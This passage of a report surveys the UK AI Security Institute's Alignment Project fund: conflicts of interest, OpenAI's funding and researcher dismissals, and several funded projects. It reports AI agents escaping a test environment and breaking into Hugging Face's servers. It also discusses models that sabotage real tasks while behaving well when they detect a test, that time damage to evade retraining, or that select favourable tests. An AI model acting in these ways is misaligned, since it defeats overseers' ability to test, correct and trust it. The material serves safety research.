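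The guidance on conflicts of interest was one sentence, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to consider them from the first quality review onwards. It did not define a conflict, or specify who had to declare one or whether a person with a conflict had to leave the discussion. Applicants did have to declare any other funding for their project. Bengio would ordinarily have had no part in assessing LawZero's proposal, and AISI may well have followed that practice.

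Banning all such connections would do more harm than good. AISI would have lost either Bengio's advice or LawZero's project, while an average grant is less than 2% of the fund.

People can disagree sharply about whether recusal is enough to deal with a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs and planned to keep both positions. ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project, and ARIA also buys a commercial licence from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards under which Clifford would withdraw from any ARIA business that might involve a conflict.

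Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal. Clifford resigned five days after taking the Anthropic job, but agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while it looked for a successor. Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and nothing connects the episode to the fund's grants. But the safeguards lasted less than a week, even though they were more specific than anything the Alignment Project has published.

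### Who controls what researchers publish

The best evidence on how company funding affects findings comes from drug research. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results about how well a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

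The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who is getting which treatment), so poor technique did not explain the gap. The bias probably enters through choices those checks miss. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

The Alignment Project gives companies fewer opportunities to influence research than drug trials do. A drug company often owns the product, helps design the trial and holds the data. OpenAI joined after the researchers had written their plans, and a theorem about debate is unlikely to affect its sales. DSIT's standard contract doesn't generally require approval before publication. I therefore expect company funding to have a much smaller effect here than in medicine, but the review has no figure for a pooled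 fund in which one company supplies a fifth of the money.

Two risks to the research's independence remain. The terms of any grants that Renaissance Philanthropy pays directly with OpenAI's money are not public, so they could include stricter rules on publication. Some grantees also test commercial models, and a finding that a lab's safeguards miss deceptive behaviour could matter to its customers in a way that a theorem would not.

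Companies have much more control when researchers need their data. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, provided data on only one week of the operation and limited other access. If that is right, OpenAI controlled what METR could examine, even though METR could publish its findings.

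### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute that autumn offers some further evidence of how OpenAI handles outside scrutiny. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, with Korbak serving as METR's technical contact. Wang had previously led a team at AISI.

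OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the Alignment Project's advisers.

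Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

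Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared. Disappearing messages would leave OpenAI with no record to check, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The reason Wang reports has nothing to do with METR, so her case doesn't fit a simple story about punishing people for talking to METR. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

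OpenAI has no such power over the Alignment Project's grantees, who work for universities, nonprofits and other employers. The effect on them would be indirect. A team studying how to monitor AI agents might need an OpenAI engineer to explain which assumptions are realistic, and an engineer unsure what the rules allow may decline to answer.

OpenAI did open itself to more scrutiny in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI did it voluntarily. In both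 the audit and the pilot, OpenAI invited credible outsiders in and then limited what they could see.

### Dependence on the companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on the labs in a similar way. It advertises "priority access to top models" when recruiting staff. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed before release. AISI also has a collaboration agreement with Microsoft, and the British government has an agreement with OpenAI.

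These arrangements make models safer, but they depend heavily on the labs' goodwill. In September Onwurah asked the government whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A lab that resented AISI's conclusions could delay sharing its next model. OpenAI's control over access gives it more influence than its grant does, because another donor could replace the £5.6 million but only OpenAI can provide its unreleased models.

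Company money has not obviously made AISI less critical of its funders. AISI's December report on monitoring was unflattering to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and AISI published it while both companies were backing the fund. That is encouraging, though readers can't tell from published reports whether AISI held anything back.

The government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Later in 2026 it moved responsibility for AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the centre of government would also have a new AI taskforce, partly to pursue the opportunities for growth from AI. Ministers who want a lab to invest in Britain may be less keen for a government institute to criticise it, whether or not the lab has given money for research.

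In Capacity's article on the February pledges, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, welcomed the investment but warned against relying too much on foreign technology companies that control data infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest, since Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft. His concern is mostly about where national data is kept, which has little to do with whether a mathematician can publish a proof. It applies more directly to computing credits, because a team that builds its experiments around Amazon's cloud may have to pay Amazon, or spend months moving its software, when the credits run out. Credits for using a lab's models create another problem, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment if the lab has withdrawn the model.

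The field may also come to depend on companies to choose its research questions. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, drawn from 2008–09 and 2018–19. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. Only 15% of the 100 papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. This doesn't show that companies caused the neglect, since academics also wrote many of the papers.

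Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to classify the topics of AI papers in a large online archive for *A Narrowing of AI Research?*. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other techniques and on AI's effects on society.

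Both studies cover research that companies took part in, so they are weak evidence about academics who receive company money through a public fund. The Alignment Project's subjects, such as complexity theory and economics, are also far from the labs' usual work. The companies' influence is likely to come through the prospect of later jobs. A young researcher on a two-year grant may want to work at a frontier lab afterwards, which would give them reason to choose a topic that the lab values. People already move often between AISI and the labs. Wang went from an internship at OpenAI to AISI and back to OpenAI, while Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI.

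### The case for taking the money

Irving writes on naml.us that no single approach to alignment is very likely to work, so he wants many organisations trying different ones. This gives more weight to his complaint that the labs explore a narrow range of strategies. Klinger and colleagues' results fit his view, although their study covered AI research in general and came out before most of today's alignment work.

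AI control is a small example of outsiders working usefully on a problem before the labs had a solution in use. OpenAI and Anthropic deployed control monitors only after AISI had begun its work, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI's research caused this.

This is a reason to fund outside researchers, whoever pays. The case for taking OpenAI's money in particular depends on what would have happened if AISI had refused it. Without another donor, roughly 12 projects would have gone unfunded. OpenAI might have spent the money on its own research, or on another competition like its Superalignment Fast Grants, in which it chose the winners itself. Either would have given the company more control over the research than its grant to AISI did.

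The drawbacks of accepting the grant are partly about appearances. OpenAI can cite it as evidence that it supports independent scrutiny, even while it restricts what auditors see. A voluntary gift may also make it seem less necessary to require labs to pay for such research. These drawbacks seem small compared with losing a fifth of the fund's projects, especially since OpenAI had so little opportunity to shape the first round.

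AISI could remove much of the remaining doubt with little effort by publishing the donor agreements, saying which funders scored proposals, naming the selection board and recording who stepped aside from which decisions. Access is harder to fix, because as long as labs decide who may examine their models, even researchers with no company funding will need their permission for some of the most important work.

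## Three funded projects in detail

AISI described three projects at length when it announced the first 60 grants, to show the range of the fund. LawZero, a nonprofit, is trying to build a capable AI system that has no goals. A group of economists is studying the rules and information that surround AI systems, and two Stanford researchers are testing a method from physics for training neural networks. The announcement did not include the amounts of these grants.

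### Scientist AI

LawZero, which the fund's adviser Yoshua Bengio founded, objects to the way companies train language models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and people often write to persuade, bargain or deceive. Developers then reward the answers that people like best. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can produce "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that the developers never specified and may not notice in the model's answers.

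Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. As an alternative, they proposed Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no ways to act, because it would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model also calculates probabilities, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, so a popular myth can score very high.

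The first step is to relabel the training data, which LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running a program enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and it would have to estimate separately whether the claim itself is true.

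Recording the source lets the system give different weight to different speakers. Suppose it starts by giving a claim about a drug a 20% chance of being true. A careful journal would endorse such a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 similar claims, the journal would endorse 16 true ones and 8 false ones, so its endorsement raises the probability to about 67%. The drug's manufacturer would advertise the claim whether or not it were true, so an advertisement leaves the probability at 20%.

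Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting process must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. Direct facts are also scarce outside science and mathematics. To address this, they propose making the system consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone asserts X, so that it practises judging truth in every subject. They say experiments must check whether this carries over to history or politics, where the system would rarely see a confirmed answer.

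### Proposing and checking explanations

Scientist AI has two main parts. The Explainer generates statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what it implies for the answer. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail this year. The Explainer generates the statement that the bridge's steel has corroded. The Predictor estimates a 40% chance of corrosion, and a risk of failure of 10% with corrosion and 1% without it. The combined risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.6%. An engineer can see that this estimate depends on corrosion and inspect the steel.

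The system would do this with many suggested explanations and average the results. The Explainer can generate a wide range of suggestions because each counts only to the extent that the Predictor assigns it a high probability. Training would also penalise probabilities that contradict each other, which makes it harder for the system to justify a conclusion with a reassuring explanation that does not support it. But a neural network may contain information that never appears in the explanations, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves this problem.

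AISI compares the arrangement to a prover and a verifier. The arrangement differs from the debate methods in AISI's research agenda, where a weaker judge hears two stronger systems argue. Here the checker is the powerful model that people need to trust, so LawZero has to explain why the checker would not develop goals.

Its answer is a training rule called consequence invariance. Developers may reward the Predictor for how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after it releases a prediction. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to forecast its results accurately, and who can do so by predicting a loss and then playing badly. If developers rewarded an AI system for forecasts that came true after release, training could favour the same trick. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by how their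 forecasts turned out in use, but they can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run.

An honest forecast can still change events. If the system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested making forecasts for an imagined world in which the system has no influence, but such a forecast is a poor guide for someone about to act on it. The 2026 design lets the Predictor estimate the effects of its own announcement. There may then be two correct answers, since forecasting that the bank will survive could keep customers from withdrawing their money. Separate code, which people can inspect, would choose between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

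The same code decides whether to release an answer at all. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, and the code withholds the answer. The 2026 paper measures the added risk as a difference in log-odds:

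Δ = logit Q(harm | release) − logit Q(harm | no release), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. The code withholds any answer whose Δ reaches a limit the designers set.

### How much the safety theorem proves

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the risk that training produces a Predictor that causes serious harm despite this check:

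P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group Predictors by how well they do on the training objective, then ask what share of each group would be dangerous if the Predictors came from random starting settings, before any training. R is the largest such share, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

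The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that the two numbers are small is difficult. For R, the researchers imagine a Predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To harm many people gradually, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

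The researchers call this figure illustrative. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, which is useful because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned one wrong rule, for example that gently worded advice is harmless, might misjudge all 10,000 replies. The relevant probability is then the probability of learning one bad rule, which could be quite high.

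Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. R is especially hard to measure for good Predictors, because a network with random settings almost never predicts well, so researchers have nothing to sample. They could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Finding some would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The theorem is useful mainly for showing what would have to be true for the method to be safe.

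### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that a good predictor can easily be turned into an agent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the commenter Raymond D pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, once someone plays the move it rates highest. A later post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, describes a user who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it.

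A reply in the LessWrong discussion was that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected for their effects. If people respond differently to such an agent, it changes what it says to get the same result. A predictor's answer depends only on what is true, so it does not adapt to people who try to stop it.

This difference is real, but it does not show that the combined system is safe. Suppose a program lists 1,000 possible actions and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal and to cause harm. The program then takes the most effective action that appears safe. Together, the program and the Predictor are an agent by any ordinary definition. The advantage over today's agents is that people can read the goal in the program's code, and the Predictor has no goal of its own that hiding a danger would serve.

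Even an honest Predictor makes mistakes, however, and the program's search would find them. If 100 of the actions are harmful but very effective, and the Predictor underestimates the harm from 2% of those, about two will appear safe. The program will prefer them because they are effective. A mistake that is rare among all the Predictor's answers could therefore be common among the actions the program takes, and a wider search would make this worse.

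Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They proposed using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests. By April 2026, Bengio was planning to build such an agent. He told podcast host Rob Wiblin that companies want agents, and that one could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He said this can be done "using the same kind of math" as the Predictor's guarantees, according to the full 80,000 Hours transcript.

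The published theorem does not yet support that. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero is still researching such agents. The case looks stronger for a more modest use, in which the Predictor checks the actions that another company's agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. Bengio expects this use to come first. It would still face the search problem if the other agent could try many actions until one passed.

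The results up to November 2026 were mostly theoretical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that researchers were still building the system. The 2026 paper thanks CIFAR and ARIA, two of the Alignment Project's backers, for support but does not list AISI, so it is unclear whether the grant paid for any of the work. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, according to Wiblin's summary, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' models would cost billions. An average Alignment Project grant would be less than 2% of what LawZero had raised.

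The money could still pay for a useful test. LawZero could retrain an existing language model on relabelled data and see whether it judges claims better and flatters users less. Bengio and colleagues think such an experiment could provide evidence for the approach, although their full design calls for training from scratch. The test would succeed if the retrained model were more honest without being much less capable, since companies would have little reason to adopt a method that greatly reduced capability.

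### Mechanism and information design

LawZero wants to remove an AI system's goals, whereas Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues assume it may have some and study how to design the conditions around it so that it behaves well anyway.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to produce a good result. For example, if the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays the second-highest bid, bidders gain nothing by understating what the item is worth to them. In information design, the rules are fixed and the designer chooses what each participant gets to know. UK AISI had cited in its agenda work by Bergemann and Morris on both subjects, along with a 2011 paper on persuasion by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The standard example from the persuasion literature shows how someone can mislead a careful listener without lying.

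In this illustration, 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

If the investigation were perfectly accurate, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it gives a positive result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with a positive result then has a 50% chance of being guilty. The judge convicts whenever that chance is at least 50%, and so convicts all 60. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the convicted defendants must be guilty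 and only 30 are.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's choice, judge convicts at 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Prosecutor's choice, judge convicts at 90% | About 33 | About 3 | About 3 |

All the prosecutor's reports are true, but the judge makes 30 mistakes with or without them.

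An AI system that writes a program and chooses how to test it could be in the prosecutor's position, with the reviewer as the judge, if its training has led it to seek approval. The last row of the table suggests that demanding stronger evidence would help. At a 90% standard, the prosecutor has to choose a much more accurate investigation, since a vague one would never lead to a conviction. But the judge must stick to the standard, even though it is tempting to convict once a report shows a 70% chance of guilt. A reviewer of AI-written programs could make the standard easier to keep by writing it into software.

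The example assumes that the prosecutor can't run several investigations and report only the best. An AI system might do that with its tests unless someone recorded them all. Developers can also retrain an AI system, whereas a judge can't change what a prosecutor wants. UK AISI notes that a system that knows this may hide information to avoid being changed.

### Choosing what an AI agent remembers

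Developers can also build an AI system that keeps no record of earlier tasks, whereas people can't forget on request. AISI says that Bergemann and Morris's project will study such "memory design", as well as how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time.

A simple calculation shows why forgetting might help. Suppose a misaligned system faces nine tests and then one real task, and would do damage if it could get away with it. The developers retrain it if it misbehaves in a test. If the system remembers the tests and knows how many there are, it can behave well nine times and then do damage on the tenth run with certainty.

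If the developers erase the system's memory after each run and make all ten runs look the same, it can't tell which one is real, so the best it can do is misbehave with some fixed probability *p* each time. To do damage, it has to behave well in all nine tests and then misbehave in the real run, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁹. This is highest when *p* is 10%, at about 3.9%. With 99 tests, the maximum falls to about 0.4%.

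Forgetting could also let AI systems make deals that people can't. A company might want to inspect a secret formula before buying it, but the seller might fear the company would then use it without paying. An AI system could inspect the formula, report whether it is worth the price, and then forget it. These examples illustrate the approach and are not findings of the project.

An assistant that remembers nothing can't learn from its mistakes or get to know a user. It also can't respond to rewards and penalties that depend on its past conduct, which are among the main tools of mechanism design. Someone has to decide which memories are worth the risk, and the economists' models could help.

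The protection also fails if the system can recognise a test without remembering earlier ones. It might notice an unrealistic detail, find a note it left in a file, or pick up on subtler clues. In a study listed in LawZero's *Research*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues altered the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a passage. The models could easily identify the affected sentence. With examples, they also learned to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique that some developers use only in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training even if the text it reads contains no sign of this.

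A broader objection is that these economic models describe agents with stable goals who choose well, while current language models are often inconsistent. The theory may become more accurate as language models become more capable, which is when it would matter most. Bergemann and Morris are also known for studying rules that work when the designer knows little about what the participants believe. A good test of the theory would be to train language models with known hidden goals, vary what they remember, and see whether they misbehave as often as predicted.

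### Energy Conserving Descent

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an earlier stage, when training determines what a model will be like. Many models can do equally well on the same training data but behave differently elsewhere. In the worst case that UK AISI describes, one of them behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals after release. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, partly determines which model training produces.

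Most optimisers are versions of gradient descent. A function F(Θ), called the loss, measures how badly the network does with weights Θ. The gradient ∇F is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimiser takes a small step the other way:

Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ − α∇F(Θₜ)

If the loss is Θ² and α = 0.1, a single weight Θ that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches the minimum at 0.

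A common improvement adds momentum, so that the weights move like a ball rolling over hills and valleys. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

Πₜ₊₁ = βΠₜ − ∇F(Θₜ), Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ + αΠₜ₊₁

Here Π is the momentum, and β is a number below 1 that acts as friction by removing part of the momentum at each step. Friction keeps the ball from rolling back and forth forever, but the ball may come to rest in a poor valley, and it is hard to predict which valley it will stop in.

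Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Bruno De Luca and Silverstein developed, has no friction. It replaces the ordinary landscape with V = (F − F₀)^η, where F₀ is roughly the lowest loss the user expects to reach and η is a setting of at least 1. In continuous time, the weights and momentum follow these equations:

dΘ/dt = 2Π/|Π|², dΠ/dt = −∇V/V

Together they keep the energy E = |Π|²V constant. If V falls to a quarter of its value, |Π|² must quadruple, so the momentum doubles. The first equation gives a speed of 2/|Π|, so the speed halves. The weights therefore slow down where the loss is low, as if the ball had become heavier. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026), a theoretical paper that thanks Silverstein for discussions, also attributes the slowing to a growing effective mass. But the ball never stops while V is above zero,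 so it can't get permanently stuck in a poor valley.

Since the weights spend more time where they move slowly, physicists can work out where they are likely to be. For a network with *n* weights, the probability density is

μ(Θ) ∝ V^(−n/2) = (F − F₀)^(−ηn/2)

If one setting of a 10-weight network has twice as much loss above F₀ as another, the lower-loss setting is 32 (2⁵) times as likely when η = 1 and 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely when η = 2. The formula requires the weights to range over enough of the loss landscape, so ECD also turns the momentum by a small random angle at each step while keeping the momentum's size the same.

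There are usually far more mediocre settings than excellent ones, which works against this preference for low loss. De Luca and colleagues calculate the balance for a simple round valley, with a loss of F₂|Θ|² + F_min. The weights are most likely to be at a distance from the bottom given by

|Θ|² = (F_min − F₀)(n − 1) / (F₂(1 + n(η − 1)))

For a million weights, with F₂ = 1 and F_min − F₀ = 0.01, the formula gives a |Θ|² of about 10,000 when η = 1 and about 0.01 when η = 2. This small change in one setting moves the typical result from far up the valley's side to very near the bottom. Ordinary optimisers have no comparable formula for the typical result.

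In tests on image, graph and language tasks, ECD performed about as well as the usual methods. Its average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.1% for Adam, a widely used optimiser, and 73.1% for gradient descent with momentum. It did best on small images but worse than Adam on both graph tasks and slightly worse on language. These differences are small, and most of the results are averages of two to four runs. The networks were much smaller than a frontier model.

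The grant will pay for larger tests. AISI says these include a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The project's title includes the term "symmetry breaking", which suggests a reason for the change. An attention block compares two lists of numbers, and rotating both in the same way leaves the comparison unchanged. In a system without friction, such a symmetry creates another quantity that stays constant, which can limit the values the weights can reach. Removing the symmetry would probably help the weights spread out as the formula requires.

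### What a predictable optimiser could do for alignment

The only property of the model that ECD's formula uses is its loss. If an honest model and a deceptive one have the same training loss, the formula gives their settings the same density. The chance of getting each kind then depends on how many settings produce it, which nobody knows how to count for a large network. Predictability alone therefore does not make the honest model more likely.

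However, it could make steering easier if researchers find a measurable difference between the two. Suppose they add a term to the loss that makes the deceptive model's loss above F₀ 1% higher. With 1,000 weights and η = 1, each honest setting becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely as each deceptive one. Even if there were 100 times as many deceptive settings, perhaps because deception was the simpler solution, training would produce an honest model about 59% of the time. AISI says the project will look at cases like this, where the aligned solution is more complex.

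The same sensitivity magnifies the effect of mistakes in the training objective. If human raters slightly preferred the deceptive model's answers, its loss above F₀ could be 1% lower, and the formula would favour each deceptive setting by a factor of about 152. ECD would follow the training objective more closely than an ordinary optimiser does, which is an advantage only if the objective is right. Even on ordinary tasks, better optimisation does not always help. In one image test by De Luca and colleagues, training loss kept falling as η rose to 4, but accuracy on new images stopped improving at 2.5.

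The formula also may not hold for large models. It describes where the weights end up once they have had time to explore the loss landscape, and a network with billions of weights may need far more time than any company would pay for. Developers also train on small batches of data, which change the landscape at every step, so ECD has to keep correcting the momentum to restore the energy.

Researchers can check this on small networks before anyone tries it on a frontier model. They could train a network on pictures in which every circle is red and every square is blue, so that it can learn to sort by either colour or shape. Showing it a blue circle would then reveal which rule it learned. If ECD correctly predicted the share of networks that learn each rule across hundreds of training runs, that would be good evidence that it can forecast more than the loss. Researchers could then try to shift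 the shares on purpose, and later repeat the experiment with larger networks to see where the predictions begin to fail.

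## The other grants and what the projects have published so far

AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and its February announcement links to a full list of awardees. Fuller descriptions appear on the winners' own websites and in their papers. Announcements describe at least ten projects, including Scientist AI, the work on mechanism and information design, and Energy Conserving Descent. Acknowledgements in papers reveal two more. These 12 are a fifth of the portfolio.

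| Lead researchers or organisation | Country | Main discipline | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Canada | Machine learning | None |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Canada | Game theory | 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year, extendable |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Canada | Physics | Same |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Canada | Statistics | Same |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Canada | Statistics | Same |
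| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, Yale and MIT | United States | Economics | None |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | United States | Physics | None |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | United States | Mathematical modelling | None |
| John Duchi, Stanford | United States | Statistics | None |
| Yael Tauman Kalai and colleagues, mostly MIT | United States | Cryptography and complexity theory | None |
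| ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | Germany | Machine learning | Five researchers for two years |
| Arcadia Impact | Britain | Machine learning | None |

The 12 projects in the table are not a representative sample. Canada has five of them, mainly because CIFAR publicised all four of its grants. Britain has only one, although AISI runs the fund. The winners come from eight countries, so at least four countries are missing from the table. Nine of the projects have leaders at universities, and the other three belong to two nonprofits and a research institute. Only the Canadian grants have published sums, which total about £360,000 for the first year, little more than 1% of the £27 million.

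### Whether models recognise a test

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the project at the ELLIS Institute, which studies models that behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, evaluators will measure a sabotage rate of 1.9%, but the model will sabotage 9.1% of real tasks.

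*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

How easily a model can spot a test depends a lot on the test, though. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models records of AISI staff using the coding assistant Claude Code for real work, mixed with records that AISI's testing software had generated on ordinary tasks. The models did little better than chance at telling them apart. That is encouraging for building realistic tests, but a task that offers a chance to sabotage research may look more suspicious than ordinary coding. Souly and colleagues list test awareness as one reason for caution about their results.

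The Tübingen team plans to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, and to develop probes and steering methods. A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a signal in a model's internal activity, such as a sign that the model is treating its situation as a test. In steering, researchers weaken or strengthen that signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the example above, steering the model to treat every test as real would raise the measured sabotage rate from 1.9% to 10%.

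Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so a change in behaviour might come from damage rather than from a change in test awareness. Model organisms help because the researchers know how the model behaves without test awareness and can check whether steering reproduces that behaviour.

### Rare failures and how to correct them

Bei Jiang's project at Amii is about failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 tests is

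1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. By the usual 95% standard, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. A service that answers 10 million questions a day would fail 100 times a day at the true rate, and about 3,000 times at the highest rate that the tests allow.

Jiang plans to borrow statistical tools from fields that deal with rare events. The announcements don't name the tools, but one common tool in those fields is splitting. Suppose a serious failure always follows two warning signs. One run in 50 shows the first sign, 1 in 50 of those shows the second, and 1 in 40 of those ends in failure, so 1 run in 100,000 fails. Researchers run the model 1,000 times, save the 20 or so runs that reach the first sign, and start 1,000 new runs from those points. They then do the same from the second sign. Under ideal conditions, these 3,000 runs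 estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 700,000 ordinary runs would.

Splitting works only when failures build up in visible stages, so it would not help with a model that behaves perfectly until its input contains a particular date or password.

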